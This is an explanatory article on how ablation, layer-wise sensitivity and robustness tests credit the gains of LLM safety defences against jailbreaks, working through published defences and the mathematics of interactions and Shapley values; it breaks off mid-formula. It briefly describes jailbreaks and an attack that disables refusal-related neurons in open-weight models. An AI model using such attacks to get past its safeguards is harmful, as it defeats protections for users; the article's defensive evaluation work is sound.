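# Ablation studies, layer-wise sensitivity analysis and robustness tests: crediting the gains of a safety method to its parts

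## Which part of a safety method deserves the credit

Researchers use ablation studies, layer-wise sensitivity analysis and robustness tests to work out which parts of a system produce its results. In AI safety, the system is usually a large language model plus whatever its developers have added to keep it from giving harmful answers. Developers rarely add just one safety measure. They may collect example conversations that end in a refusal, change the training objective, adjust the network's internal activity while it writes and filter its output, then publish one headline figure for all of these measures together.

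Suppose a method has three parts: a set of training examples (A), an extra term in the training objective (B) and a filter on the model's answers (C). The attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer, is 60% without these parts and 30% with all three. The developers want to know how much of the 30-point drop each part caused, and they have no grounds for crediting each with 10 points. When they switch off only the filter, the rate rises from 30% to 45%, a difference of 15 points. When they add only the filter to the original model, the rate falls from 60% to 55%, a difference of 5 points. Both measurements are correct. A team deciding whether to drop the filter to save computation needs the 15-point figure, but the 5-point figure is a better starting point for a team that wants to add the filter to another undefended model.

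### Modules and measures

A module, or part, is one separable component of a safety method. It may be a set of training data, a term in the loss (the number that training reduces), or a whole stage of training, such as a round of learning from human preferences. Some modules don't change training, such as an edit to the activity of certain layers of the network, or a filter. A filter is typically a second model that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

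Researchers judge these modules on three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeed, so lower is safer. These attempts are usually jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the system fails to answer. General ability is the model's score on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

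How much credit a module gets can depend entirely on which measure is used. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Four modules were added one after another to Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, a small open model: data on single-message attacks, data on multi-message attacks, harmless questions about sensitive subjects with helpful answers, and a "separation" loss that keeps the model's internal representations of refusals and of such harmless questions apart. The figures below are for one multi-message attack, one set of harmless questions that sound harmful, and MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge.

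| Version | Attack success | Over-refusal | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.0% | 5.6% | 74.3% |
| + single-message attack data | 63.0% | 14.7% | 74.2% |
| + multi-message attack data | 15.5% | 43.7% | 74.2% |
| + harmless sensitive questions | 15.5% | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| + separation loss | 17.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% |

The multi-message attack data accounts for 47.5 points of the 58.5-point reduction in attack success. Adding the harmless questions makes no difference, and the separation loss makes the result two points worse. But the loss helps reduce over-refusal, so it would be a mistake to drop it based on attack success alone. With only the attack data, the model refuses 43.7% of harmless questions, and the other two modules together lower that to 15%. Lu and colleagues also argue that very high over-refusal makes the attack success rate unreliable, since a model can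 lower that rate by refusing requests indiscriminately.

The knowledge score hardly moves in that experiment, but a module's main effect can be on general ability. *Eraser* (2024) trains a model to unlearn harmful knowledge, using one loss term for forgetting, one to retain general knowledge and one to preserve the refusals the model already gives. With the forgetting term alone, the defence was excellent but general ability was severely impaired. Restoring the general-knowledge term recovered most of the lost ability. Measuring only attack success rates would have made the forgetting term look sufficient by itself.

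### A notation for the gain

Let S be the set of modules that are on, and ASR(S) the attack success rate with exactly those modules. The safety gain over the undefended baseline is

v(S) = ASR(∅) − ASR(S),

in percentage points, where ∅ is the empty set, meaning no modules at all. By definition v(∅) = 0, and v(S) is negative if the modules make the model easier to attack. In the opening example v({A, B, C}) = 60 − 30 = 30, v({A, B}) = 60 − 45 = 15 and v({C}) = 60 − 55 = 5. Over-refusal and general ability stay outside v and need their own columns.

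Three modules give eight possible sets, and the developers in the example have measured four of them, counting the baseline. They have not yet measured A alone or B alone. Much of the disagreement about credit comes from people drawing conclusions about sets that nobody has tested.

### Where ablation comes from

In biology and surgery, ablation is the removal or destruction of tissue. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens made it an experimental method in the early nineteenth century. In *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System*, he asked whether sensation, movement and intellect depend on separate parts of the nervous system or the same one. He destroyed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* describes this as a pioneering way to find the regions necessary for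 a behaviour.

Flourens's results are also an early warning that an imprecise ablation may miss a local effect. Animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum, and movement and judgment when he removed the cerebrum. But the instruments of the time could not make precise lesions. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, he found no specific mental deficit from small lesions, and so he concluded that mental functions are spread over the whole cerebrum.

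Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, brought ablation to computer systems in a tutorial on speech understanding published in 1975. Engineers had designed every component of such a system but still could not tell how much each one contributed to the whole. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) summarises Newell's method as removing a component and observing the change in performance. He required that the system degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, though less well, without the component. If the system simply stops, the experiment shows little more than that something else depended on the component. Many later AI programs were too brittle to meet this condition, but a researcher could instead replace a sophisticated component with a deliberately crude one, such as replacing a complex control strategy with exhaustive search.

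Safety modules mostly meet Newell's condition. A model still answers without its filter, and training still produces a model when one loss term is removed. A training stage that later stages build on is harder to remove, and replacing it with a substitute may be the only fair comparison.

Speech research also produced an early example of a more thorough design. Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, tested every combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to process an utterance from left to right or outwards from islands within it. Testing every combination made it possible to analyse interactions, where the effect of one choice changes with another.

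Researchers working on neural networks later brought the method back towards its biological origin. Following lesion work in fruit flies and vertebrates, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, damaged two trained image-recognition networks to study how they organise what they have learned. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) places brain lesions and network ablations in the same class of intervention. Most published ablations have a more modest purpose. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, researchers often run them to justify a design after the fact, by showing that a new module brings a measurable benefit. This only requires showing that each removal makes some result worse, which is not enough to assign shares of the credit.

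Clinical psychology uses the same design under another name to test therapies, which also combine several components. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes two ways to test these components. A dismantling study compares the full treatment with a version that lacks at least one component, and an additive study adds a component to an existing treatment. AI researchers would call these leave-one-out and add-one-in tests, though a strict add-one-in test starts from the undefended model.

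Marsha Linehan's dismantling study of dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder, shows how such a test can save treatment time. *What Works in the Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder* reports that the full package did better on self-harm, anxiety and depression than individual therapy without the skills group. It did not do significantly better than a version built on the skills group, although patients received an average of 55.3 hours of treatment in the full package and 31.7 in the skills version.

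### What each method asks

An ablation study measures what a method loses when a given part is removed. Layer-wise sensitivity analysis shows which layers of the network the behaviour is sensitive to. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the researcher disturbs, replaces or edits one layer at a time and records the change in a safety measure. A robustness test checks whether a contribution measured under one set of conditions holds under others, such as a different attack or model.

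A recent defence called TERM comes with experiments of all three sorts, or close to it. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, leave the model's weights alone. At one chosen layer their method tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. When the spread rises, the method shrinks, or even reverses, the update that this layer makes to the model's running computation. They removed four modules in turn:

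- the prompt baseline, which compares the spread with its level while the model was reading the prompt;
- accumulation, which averages the signal over successive steps;
- normalisation, which rescales the signal by its recent size;
- reversal, the permission to flip the layer's update as well as shrink it.

They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, with seven jailbreak attacks and two sets of harmless requests. They report defence success, and the table shows attack success, which is 100% minus their figure.

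| Version | Attack success | Gain v, in points | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.86% | 0 | 5.60% |
| Full method | 3.00% | 58.86 | 1.43% |
| Without normalisation | 59.14% | 2.72 | 4.63% |
| Without reversal | 58.29% | 3.57 | 3.30% |
| Without prompt baseline | 6.29% | 55.57 | 77.83% |
| Without accumulation | 6.00% | 55.86 | 83.40% |

To choose the layer, Dang and colleagues scored every layer of nine models by how well the spread of attention there separates harmful prompts from school mathematics problems. The best layers were mostly early to middle ones, though the depth varied by model. A layer that separates the two sets of prompts well is not necessarily where an intervention has the most effect. Mathematics problems also differ from harmful prompts in many ways besides harm, so the scores may partly reflect those differences.

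They also ran the full method on other models. It raised defence success from 44.57% to 87.00% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.71% to 68.43% on Qwen3-8B, a larger model of the same family. The ablation covers only Llama-3.1-8B, and the percentage-point gains attributed to each part there cannot carry over to Qwen3-8B, where the whole method gains less than two points.

### Necessary, sufficient, how much, and why

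The sentence "this part is responsible for the improvement" can mean four different claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and a single ablation table rarely supports all four.

A part is necessary if the gain collapses without it. Normalisation is necessary in TERM, where removing it cuts the gain from 58.86 points to 2.72. Whether a part is necessary depends on the rest of the method. If two filters catch the same attacks, each will look unnecessary while the other is running, and a developer who removes both because of two separate ablations will let those attacks through.

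A part is sufficient if it delivers the gain by itself, or enough of the gain for the purpose. Testing this requires a version with only that part and a baseline to compare it with. Watkins and Newbold show how easily people skip the baseline. In a well-known trial, Jacobson and colleagues compared three versions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression: behavioural activation (broadly, getting patients to do more) alone, behavioural activation with work on negative thoughts, and the full package, which added work on deeper beliefs. The three versions did not differ significantly, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation alone was sufficient. The trial could not show this, because every patient received behavioural activation. Nobody measured v(∅), so there was no measured gain to credit to any part, and the patients might have improved as much with a sympathetic therapist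 and none of the techniques. The trial also had only 50 patients in each group, whereas Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate of 274 to detect the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

Most people want to know how much each part contributes, but that is the hardest claim to establish. The losses from TERM's four removals add up to 117.72 points, exactly twice the total gain of 58.86. This is because normalisation and reversal are each useless, or nearly useless, without the other. Removing either one loses almost the whole gain, so the sum counts it twice. A figure such as "normalisation contributes 56 points" therefore describes only the loss from removing normalisation from the full method.

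The remaining claim is that the part works by the mechanism its designers intended. Watkins and Newbold distinguish the active component of a therapy from its active mechanism. For example, behavioural activation could be the component that helps and still work by changing how patients think. Ablation mainly provides evidence about the component. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), ablation is used to find the causal importance of a network's components, not the causal relationships between them.

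Removing the prompt baseline from TERM raises the attack success rate only from 3% to 6.29%, but it makes the defence refuse more than three quarters of harmless requests. Dang and colleagues conclude that the baseline makes the defence selective, and the results support this. Their explanation is that each prompt needs its own reference level, but there could be a simpler one. If removing the baseline meant feeding in the raw spread of attention, which is never negative, the signal would stay high on every prompt and the defence would intervene all the time. A badly set threshold could have the same effect. Replacing each prompt's baseline with one fixed average for all prompts would distinguish the two explanations. If over-refusal stayed low, the method would need a sensible reference level, but not one tailored to each prompt.

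## Removing or adding one part at a time

In the opening example, the filter made a 15-point difference when removed from the full method and a 5-point difference when added to the undefended model. Most published ablation tables use one of these two measurements or add the parts in sequence. In this section, N is the full set of modules and k is the number of modules in it.

A leave-one-out test starts from the full method. The researchers build it again without module i, keep everything else the same, run both versions on the same attacks and subtract:

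L(i) = v(N) − v(N without i) = ASR(N without i) − ASR(N).

The undefended attack success rate cancels out, so researchers can run this test without measuring the undefended model. But then they cannot tell whether a 15-point loss is most of the method's gain or a small part of it.

An add-one-in test starts from the undefended model and adds module i alone:

A(i) = v({i}) − v(∅) = ASR(∅) − ASR({i}).

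A cumulative table also starts from the undefended model, but each row keeps the modules of the rows above it. With the modules numbered in the order of the rows, module i gets

C(i) = v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1}).

A module's credit in a cumulative table depends on its place in the order. The first module added gets its add-one-in figure and the last gets its leave-one-out figure, so the filter in the opening example would get 5 points if added first and 15 if added last. The table still looks like a breakdown of the gain because the credits add up to v(N) in any order, since each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

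The earlier X-Boundary table added parts cumulatively. Its 13 points for single-message attack data are an add-one-in result, and the two-point drop from the separation loss is a leave-one-out result. The 47.5 points for multi-message data are neither, because they apply only when the single-message data is present and the other two modules are absent.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports another cumulative sequence, for a Claude model with one filter on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. The test prompts were a sample from people whom Anthropic had paid to look for jailbreaks. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% once the input filter was added and 0.5% once the output filter was added too. This order credits safety training with 2 percentage points, the input filter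 with 12 and the output filter with 1.5. But only 2 points were left to remove when the output filter was added. In a later version of the system, output filters did better than input filters on unfamiliar attacks, so the 1.5 points may reflect the filter's place in the order more than its quality.

### Two filters and three sets of credits

Removing and adding one part at a time give the most different results when parts duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose 60% of attacks succeed against an undefended model, and none succeed against a model with two filters. The filters might duplicate each other, so that either alone blocks every attack. Or they might depend on each other, so that neither alone blocks any, because every attack is in disguised text that one filter must decode before the other can recognise the harmful request.

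| Case and design | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sum, as share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Either is enough: add-one-in | 60 | 60 | 200% |
| Either is enough: cumulative, filter 1 first | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Only both work: leave-one-out | 60 | 60 | 200% |
| Only both work: add-one-in | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Only both work: cumulative, filter 1 first | 0 | 60 | 100% |

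*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) works through the "either is enough" case for investment managers, who want to know which features of a strategy earned its return. Moehle and colleagues want the credits to add up to the whole result and identical features to get equal credit. Leave-one-out and add-one-in treat identical features alike, but their credits often don't add up to the whole. Cumulative credits do, but one of two identical features can get all the credit. Moehle and colleagues argue that, intuitively, the two features should share the credit equally in both cases. The Shapley value, which averages a part's credit over all possible orders of adding the parts, does this and gives each filter 30 points.

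If the parts don't interact, the three designs give the same figures. A leave-one-out sum far above 100% therefore suggests that parts depend on each other, and a sum far below 100% suggests that they duplicate each other. A sum near 100% is much weaker evidence that the parts are independent, because these two effects can cancel out. For example, a method might have four filters, of which two interchangeable ones remove 30 points and two mutually dependent ones remove another 30. Leave-one-out credits the filters with 0, 0, 30 and 30 points. These add up to the total gain of 60, but the interchangeable pair gets no credit for the 30 points it removes.

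### CRAFT: a ranking without shares

CRAFT is a training method for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may refuse a request in its final answer after working through harmful material in its reasoning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, try to prevent this with two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to keep its internal representations of safe, unsafe and borderline reasoning apart. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward. It has three rewards:

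- the latent reward, for reasoning whose internal representation is close to the safe region;
- the text reward, for a final answer that an outside evaluator scores as safe;
- the consistency reward, for agreement between the safety estimated from the internal representation and the safety of the final answer.

They trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, each with a different reward removed. Their jailbreak score runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer, and averages results for the reasoning and the final answers on two benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores.

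| Version | Average jailbreak score | Loss from removal | Loss as share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.524 | | |
| Full method | 0.099 | | |
| Without consistency reward | 0.371 | 0.272 | 64% |
| Without latent reward | 0.353 | 0.254 | 60% |
| Without text reward | 0.279 | 0.180 | 42% |

Luo and colleagues describe these losses as increases of 27.2%, 25.4% and 18.0%, which are differences on the 0-to-1 scale written as percentages. The relative increases are much larger. Without the consistency reward, the score is almost four times that of the full method.

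The rewards can be ranked by how much the full method loses without each one, and the order is the same for reasoning and final answers on both benchmarks. On this evidence, a developer who had to drop one reward from this model should drop the text reward.

These figures add up to 166% of the gain, so they cannot be shares of it. The total exceeds 100% because some of the gain depends on several rewards at once. Scaling the figures down to 39%, 36% and 25% would make them add up to 100%, but the experiment doesn't show that this joint gain divides in those proportions.

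Another ablation by Luo and colleagues helps locate the joint gain. Leaving out the first training stage gave a score of 0.423, the worst of all the ablations. But the latent and consistency rewards cannot work without that stage, so this version kept only the text reward. The result is therefore an add-one-in test of the text reward, not a measure of the first stage alone. Adding the text reward by itself improves the undefended score by 0.101, while removing it from the full method worsens the score by 0.180.

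Adding the first stage and the latent reward to the text reward improves the score by 0.052. Adding the first stage and the consistency reward instead improves it by 0.070, and adding all three improves it by 0.324. Most of that 0.324 appears only when the latent and consistency rewards are both present, so the leave-one-out losses count it twice, as they did for normalisation and reversal in TERM.

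### ABS-Align: changing how a step is done

Removing a whole step shows whether it matters, but not which of its features matter. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tested several features of one step separately. In models whose weights are public, refusal often depends on a small share of the neurons, and an attacker who disables those neurons gets a model that answers harmful requests. Their method, ABS-Align, addresses this weakness by finding these safety neurons and gradually disabling them during further training, starting with the most important. The rest of the network has to learn to refuse without them, and ABS-Align re-enables them when training ends.

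The ablations used Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, and an attack that searches for safety neurons and disables them. The attack score runs from 0 to 1, and the over-refusal figures come from 100 harmless requests.

| Version | Attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.71 | 2% |
| Further training, no neurons disabled | 0.52 | 7% |
| Random neurons disabled gradually | 0.50 | 6% |
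| All safety neurons disabled from the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| All disabled at the start, then gradually restored | 0.31 | 3% |
| Full method | 0.23 | 4% |

Further training alone accounts for a good part of the improvement, lowering the score from 0.71 to 0.52. The choice of neurons to disable also matters. Disabling the same number of random neurons on the same schedule gives 0.50, hardly better than disabling none, so any general sturdiness a network gains from being damaged during training explains little of the remaining improvement. The schedule matters too, since disabling all the safety neurons at once gives 0.38, compared with 0.23 for disabling them gradually.

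In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's table, the full method refuses 4% of harmless requests, compared with 7% when no neurons are disabled and 6% when random neurons are disabled. But they write that it refuses slightly more than the other two versions. The table supports their method better than that claim does, since the full method is then safer without refusing more harmless requests, though the difference is only two or three requests out of 100.

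### What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a part of a safety method usually removes something else with it. A model trained without one of its datasets trains on fewer examples, a model that skips a stage gets less training, and a system without its filter has fewer parameters and does less computation per request. Any of these differences could explain a drop in safety, so a fair comparison keeps the amounts of data, computation and parameters as equal as possible.

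The versions of ABS-Align were trained with the same number of examples, learning rate and optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). This rules out some explanations for their different scores, but equal settings can still favour the full method. ABS-Align's attack score was 0.45 with one pass through the training data and 0.32 with four, both worse than the 0.23 at the standard training length. Training length alone therefore changes the score about as much as some of the design choices under test. If the standard length suits the full method best, the version with no neurons disabled might do better with a different one. A stricter comparison would tune each version separately, with the same tuning budget.

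A sham version of a part keeps its form but removes the content that is supposed to make it work, as a placebo does in medicine. The random neurons in ABS-Align are a sham version. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses the same kind of control in models that combine two types of layer. When the experiment removes a group of layers, the control removes the same number at random. If both removals do equal damage, the chosen layers have no special role.

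The appropriate sham depends on the module. Researchers can replace a set of refusal examples with an equal number of ordinary conversations, or a specialised filter with a general-purpose one of the same size. A sham could also solve CRAFT's problem with its first training stage. Training that stage on shuffled safety labels would still give the latent and consistency rewards regions to use, but those regions would be unrelated to safety.

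Researchers can also follow Newell and replace a sophisticated part with a simpler one. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that builds test sets, and its ablations keep the underlying language model fixed. One version replaces the agent that finds source material with a plain text-search tool, and another replaces the structured procedure for writing test items with a single lightweight agent. These comparisons measure how much the sophisticated part improves on a simpler one, which is often what a developer needs to know. They don't measure how much it improves on having no such part, which can be a very different amount.

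### Comparing versions at the same over-refusal rate

A defence that refuses more prompts usually stops more attacks, so two versions with different over-refusal rates are hard to compare. The prototype filters that Sharma and colleagues gave to their paid attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Some of the 12 points credited to the input filter may therefore have come from a high overall refusal rate. A redesigned version refused about 1.74% of traffic and had a lower attack success rate on the same sample of prompts, although the attackers had not been trying to break that version.

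This kind of filter scores each text for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests and more attacks. In their main automated evaluation, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful blocking within fixed limits. Under one limit, refusals on real conversations with several messages could rise by at most 0.5 points.

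They trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For a system meant to block only information about chemical weapons, the permitted topics included school chemistry, cooking and water purification. In one ablation, they left out the examples generated from permitted topics but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including those examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

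Training on harmless examples helps a filter catch attacks, and Sharma and colleagues think the likely reason is the calibration of the thresholds. An invented example illustrates how this could work. At a threshold of 0.5, the full filter blocks 95% of attacks and 3% of harmless requests. A filter trained without the harmless topics gives high scores to almost anything about chemistry, so at the same threshold it blocks 97% of attacks and 20% of harmless requests. Judged by attacks alone, the harmless examples appear to make the system two percentage points less safe. But a developer who can tolerate only 3% over-refusal has to raise the second filter's threshold, perhaps to 0.9, where it blocks only 55% of attacks. At equal over-refusal, the filter trained with harmless examples therefore blocks 40 percentage points more of the attacks.

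A leave-one-out loss should therefore specify the over-refusal rate r at which the researchers set both versions:

L(i, r) = ASR(N without i, at r) − ASR(N, at r).

The threshold explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't isolate it. Leaving out the harmless topics also changes the ratio of harmful to harmless examples and, unless other text replaces them, the amount of training data. Sharma and colleagues found elsewhere that more training data made the filters more robust. A good control would be to replace the omitted examples with an equal number of harmless examples on unrelated subjects.

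They came close to this in a follow-up, which divided the permitted topics into three groups and left out one at a time. The groups were harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects other than chemistry, which this particular filter was supposed to let through. Leaving out any group made the filters worse, especially the output filter, and no single group mattered most for both. Examples far from chemistry evidently helped too, so the benefit does not come only from teaching the filter to tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry.

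Many modules have no threshold to adjust. For a training method, researchers can vary the proportion of harmless examples or the weight of a loss term and plot attack success against over-refusal for each version. If training that many versions takes too much compute, they can at least report both rates and limit their claims to cases where one version is no worse on either. ABS-Align is no worse on either rate than the version with no neurons disabled, and TERM is no worse on either than the version without its prompt baseline. CRAFT's ablation table has no over-refusal column, so its ranking could change if the versions refuse harmless requests at different rates.

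### Which ablations authors run, and which they leave out

In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers. Of these, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. They also collected 350 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, for which reviewers had suggested specific missing ablations, about two per paper. In 41 of the 50 submissions checked, the submitting authors accepted the suggestions as valid and added the experiments in their replies or in a revision.

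The collection also tests whether language models can plan ablations. In one task, a model reads a paper's description of its method and proposes up to five ablations. In the other, it reads a full submission and proposes up to two missing ones. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, found 45% of the authors' and reviewers' ablations on average, and about a third of its proposals matched one of them. On a small set of papers, ten doctoral students who proposed ablations from the method descriptions scored 0.66 on F1, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right ablations and avoiding wrong ones.

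A proposal that matches nothing on the list can still be useful. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the authors' ablations, 7 were valuable additions, and 40 were neither. All the models were better at proposing removals than modifications. When they proposed a modification, they often changed a numerical setting where the authors had substituted a meaningful alternative.

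A later paper, *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked models to plan all the experiments for 300 papers. GPT-5.2 scored each part of the plans from 0 to 5 against the experiments in the original papers, and may have favoured its own plans. For ablation studies, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 3.60, while most other models scored between 2.4 and 2.8. No model reached 3 for its choice of datasets, comparison methods or measures. Web search didn't help, and GPT-5.2's ablation score fell to 2.93 with it. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

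Reading an ablation table critically is a separate skill from planning one. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 small research tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent has to check a colleague's draft ablation table against the experiment logs and summarise it. The invented table adds modules cumulatively, and accuracy rises from 61.2 for the baseline to 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with B added and 67.7 with C added. The colleague wants to conclude that A provides the largest gain. Even if every number matched the logs, the table would not establish this, because A was added first and nobody measured B or C without it.

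Another task has an invented table covering six of the eight possible combinations of three modules, A, B and C. The two missing combinations have B on and A off. The text with the table claims that A is the most important module and that removing it always causes a large drop. But the leave-one-out test for A requires the version with only B and C, which is missing. If that version did nearly as well as the full method, the claim would be wrong. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 68.3% of all 82 tasks, which cover much more than ablation.

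## Measuring synergy by testing combinations

When a module's effect depends on what else is running, leave-one-out and add-one-in tests give different figures for it. Researchers have to run the modules in combination to measure that dependence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a clean ablation result for each component does not show that the components are independent.

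The smallest suitable test has two modules, A and B, and four versions of the system: neither module, A alone, B alone and both. This is a full factorial test, meaning a test of every on/off combination, which takes 2^k versions for k modules. Suppose attack success is 40% with neither module, 20% with A, 20% with B and 10% with both. Writing AB for the set of both modules, the gains are v(A) = 20, v(B) = 20 and v(AB) = 30 percentage points. The interaction is

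I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 30 − 20 − 20 + 0 = −10.

The separate effects add up to a gain of 40 points, but the two modules together gain only 30, so the interaction is −10 points. A negative interaction means the modules are at least partly redundant, and a positive one means synergy.

The same formula explains why the one-at-a-time tests disagree. A's leave-one-out figure is v(AB) − v(B), or 10 points, and its add-one-in figure is v(A) − v(∅), or 20 points. The interaction is the first figure minus the second, or −10 points, so A adds 10 points less when B is present, and the same is true of B when A is present. Anyone who uses raw attack success rates instead of gains will get +10, because a lower rate is better, and may mistakenly report synergy.

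### The same results on three scales

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses this formula and limits the result to "that metric scale". This limit is necessary because the four rates in the example can support any of three conclusions, depending on the scale.

| Scale | Neither | A | B | Both | Prediction for both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | Redundant |
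| Times the rate has halved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Independent |
| Average attempts per success | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | Synergistic |

The predicted combined effect is the sum of the modules' separate effects, measured on the same scale. In percentage points, the two modules together reduce the attack success rate by 10 points less than predicted. As ratios, their effects are exactly independent, since each module halves the rate whether or not the other is present. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker needs 2.5 attempts on average to break the undefended model. Each module alone adds 2.5 attempts, so the prediction for both is 5, but together they add 7.5.

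All three rows are correct, and a claim of synergy therefore means little until its author states the scale. The choice should follow from the decision:

- Percentage points suit a decision about how many harmful answers a module prevents for its cost. Out of 10,000 attempts, B prevents 2,000 successes on an otherwise undefended model, but only 1,000 when A is already running.
- Ratios suit a prediction for a setting with a different starting rate. If only 8% of attacks succeed without a defence, subtracting 30 points gives an impossible −22%, while halving twice gives 2%. Ratios are also the natural scale for asking whether two filters miss attacks independently of each other.
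- Attempts per success suit a decision about determined attackers, provided that repeated attempts really are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer.

Unlike percentage points, ratios can give a different result when a paper reports defence success instead of attack success. Defence success in the example is 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Each module multiplies that rate by 4/3, so the prediction for both is 107%, and modules that looked independent now look redundant. Ratios also break down when a version stops every attack, because no number of halvings brings a rate to zero.

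Some interactions hold on every scale that keeps the versions in the same order. Two modules are synergistic on all such scales if neither does anything alone but together they lower the rate, and they are redundant if each alone lowers it as much as both together. Claims of synergy are most convincing when the modules do little alone but lower the rate together, and they depend most on the choice of scale when both modules work well alone, as in the example.

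### When one of the four versions is missing

Published ablations often leave out one of the four versions. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that take both images and text. Its detection module divides an image into patches, compares each patch with descriptions of unsafe content and masks the suspicious patches. Its calibration module adds a safety instruction to the prompt and increases the middle layers' attention to it. The ablation used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

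| Version | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| Calibration only | 32.12% | 8.05 |
| Detection only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Both modules | 10.31% | 8.63 |

Calibration alone gains 13.92 points, and adding detection to it gains another 21.81. Zhu and colleagues conclude that combining the modules works best, and among the three versions they report it clearly does. But the interaction depends on the missing rate. If d is the percentage of unsafe answers with detection alone, then

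I = 35.73 − 13.92 − (46.04 − d) = d − 24.23.

If d were above 24.23%, the modules would be synergistic when measured in percentage points. When measured as ratios, the threshold is 14.78%, the rate at which calibration would remove the same proportion of unsafe answers with and without detection. Between 14.78% and 24.23%, the modules would be redundant in percentage points but synergistic as ratios. The missing rate also affects which module looks more important. If detection alone left more than 32.12% of answers unsafe, calibration would be the stronger module by both the add-one-in and the leave-one-out test, although the published figures give detection the larger gain.

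Zhu and colleagues did run detection alone on two closed models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4V, where it raised safety scores of about 7 by 0.05 to 0.21. Those small gains suggest that detection may do little by itself, but they come from other models and another measure, so they can't replace the missing test. That test would have been quick to run, since neither module needs training and the full method took 42 minutes on this benchmark.

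Leave-one-out tests can sometimes establish synergy without a version that lacks both parts, because an attack success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the TERM ablation described earlier, the rate was 3.00% with both normalisation and reversal, 59.14% without normalisation and 58.29% without reversal. Dang and colleagues did not report a version without either. If its rate is x, the interaction is 59.14 + 58.29 − 3.00 − x, or 114.43 − x, which is at least 14.43 points. If the two parts were independent on a ratio scale, x would be 1,149%, which is impossible. Normalisation and reversal are therefore synergistic on both the additive and ratio scales.

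That works only when each removal does a lot of damage. *DefenSee* (2025) describes a defence with three modules for analysing images and claims a "synergistic advantage" from combining them. Its ablation compares the full set with the three versions that lack one module each. The full set achieves the lowest attack success rate in eight categories of attack, compared with six for the other combinations. This is a reason to keep all three modules, but it doesn't establish synergy, because partly redundant modules could produce the same pattern. For sexual content, all four versions score 0%. Removing any one module doesn't raise the rate there, so no two modules can show synergy in percentage points while the third is running.

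### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

After testing all four versions, a developer may still want to divide the total gain between the modules. The Shapley value does this by averaging what a module adds over all the orders in which the modules can be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate to earn a joint payoff. In the running example, A adds 20 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 15, and B's is also 15.

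For k modules, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

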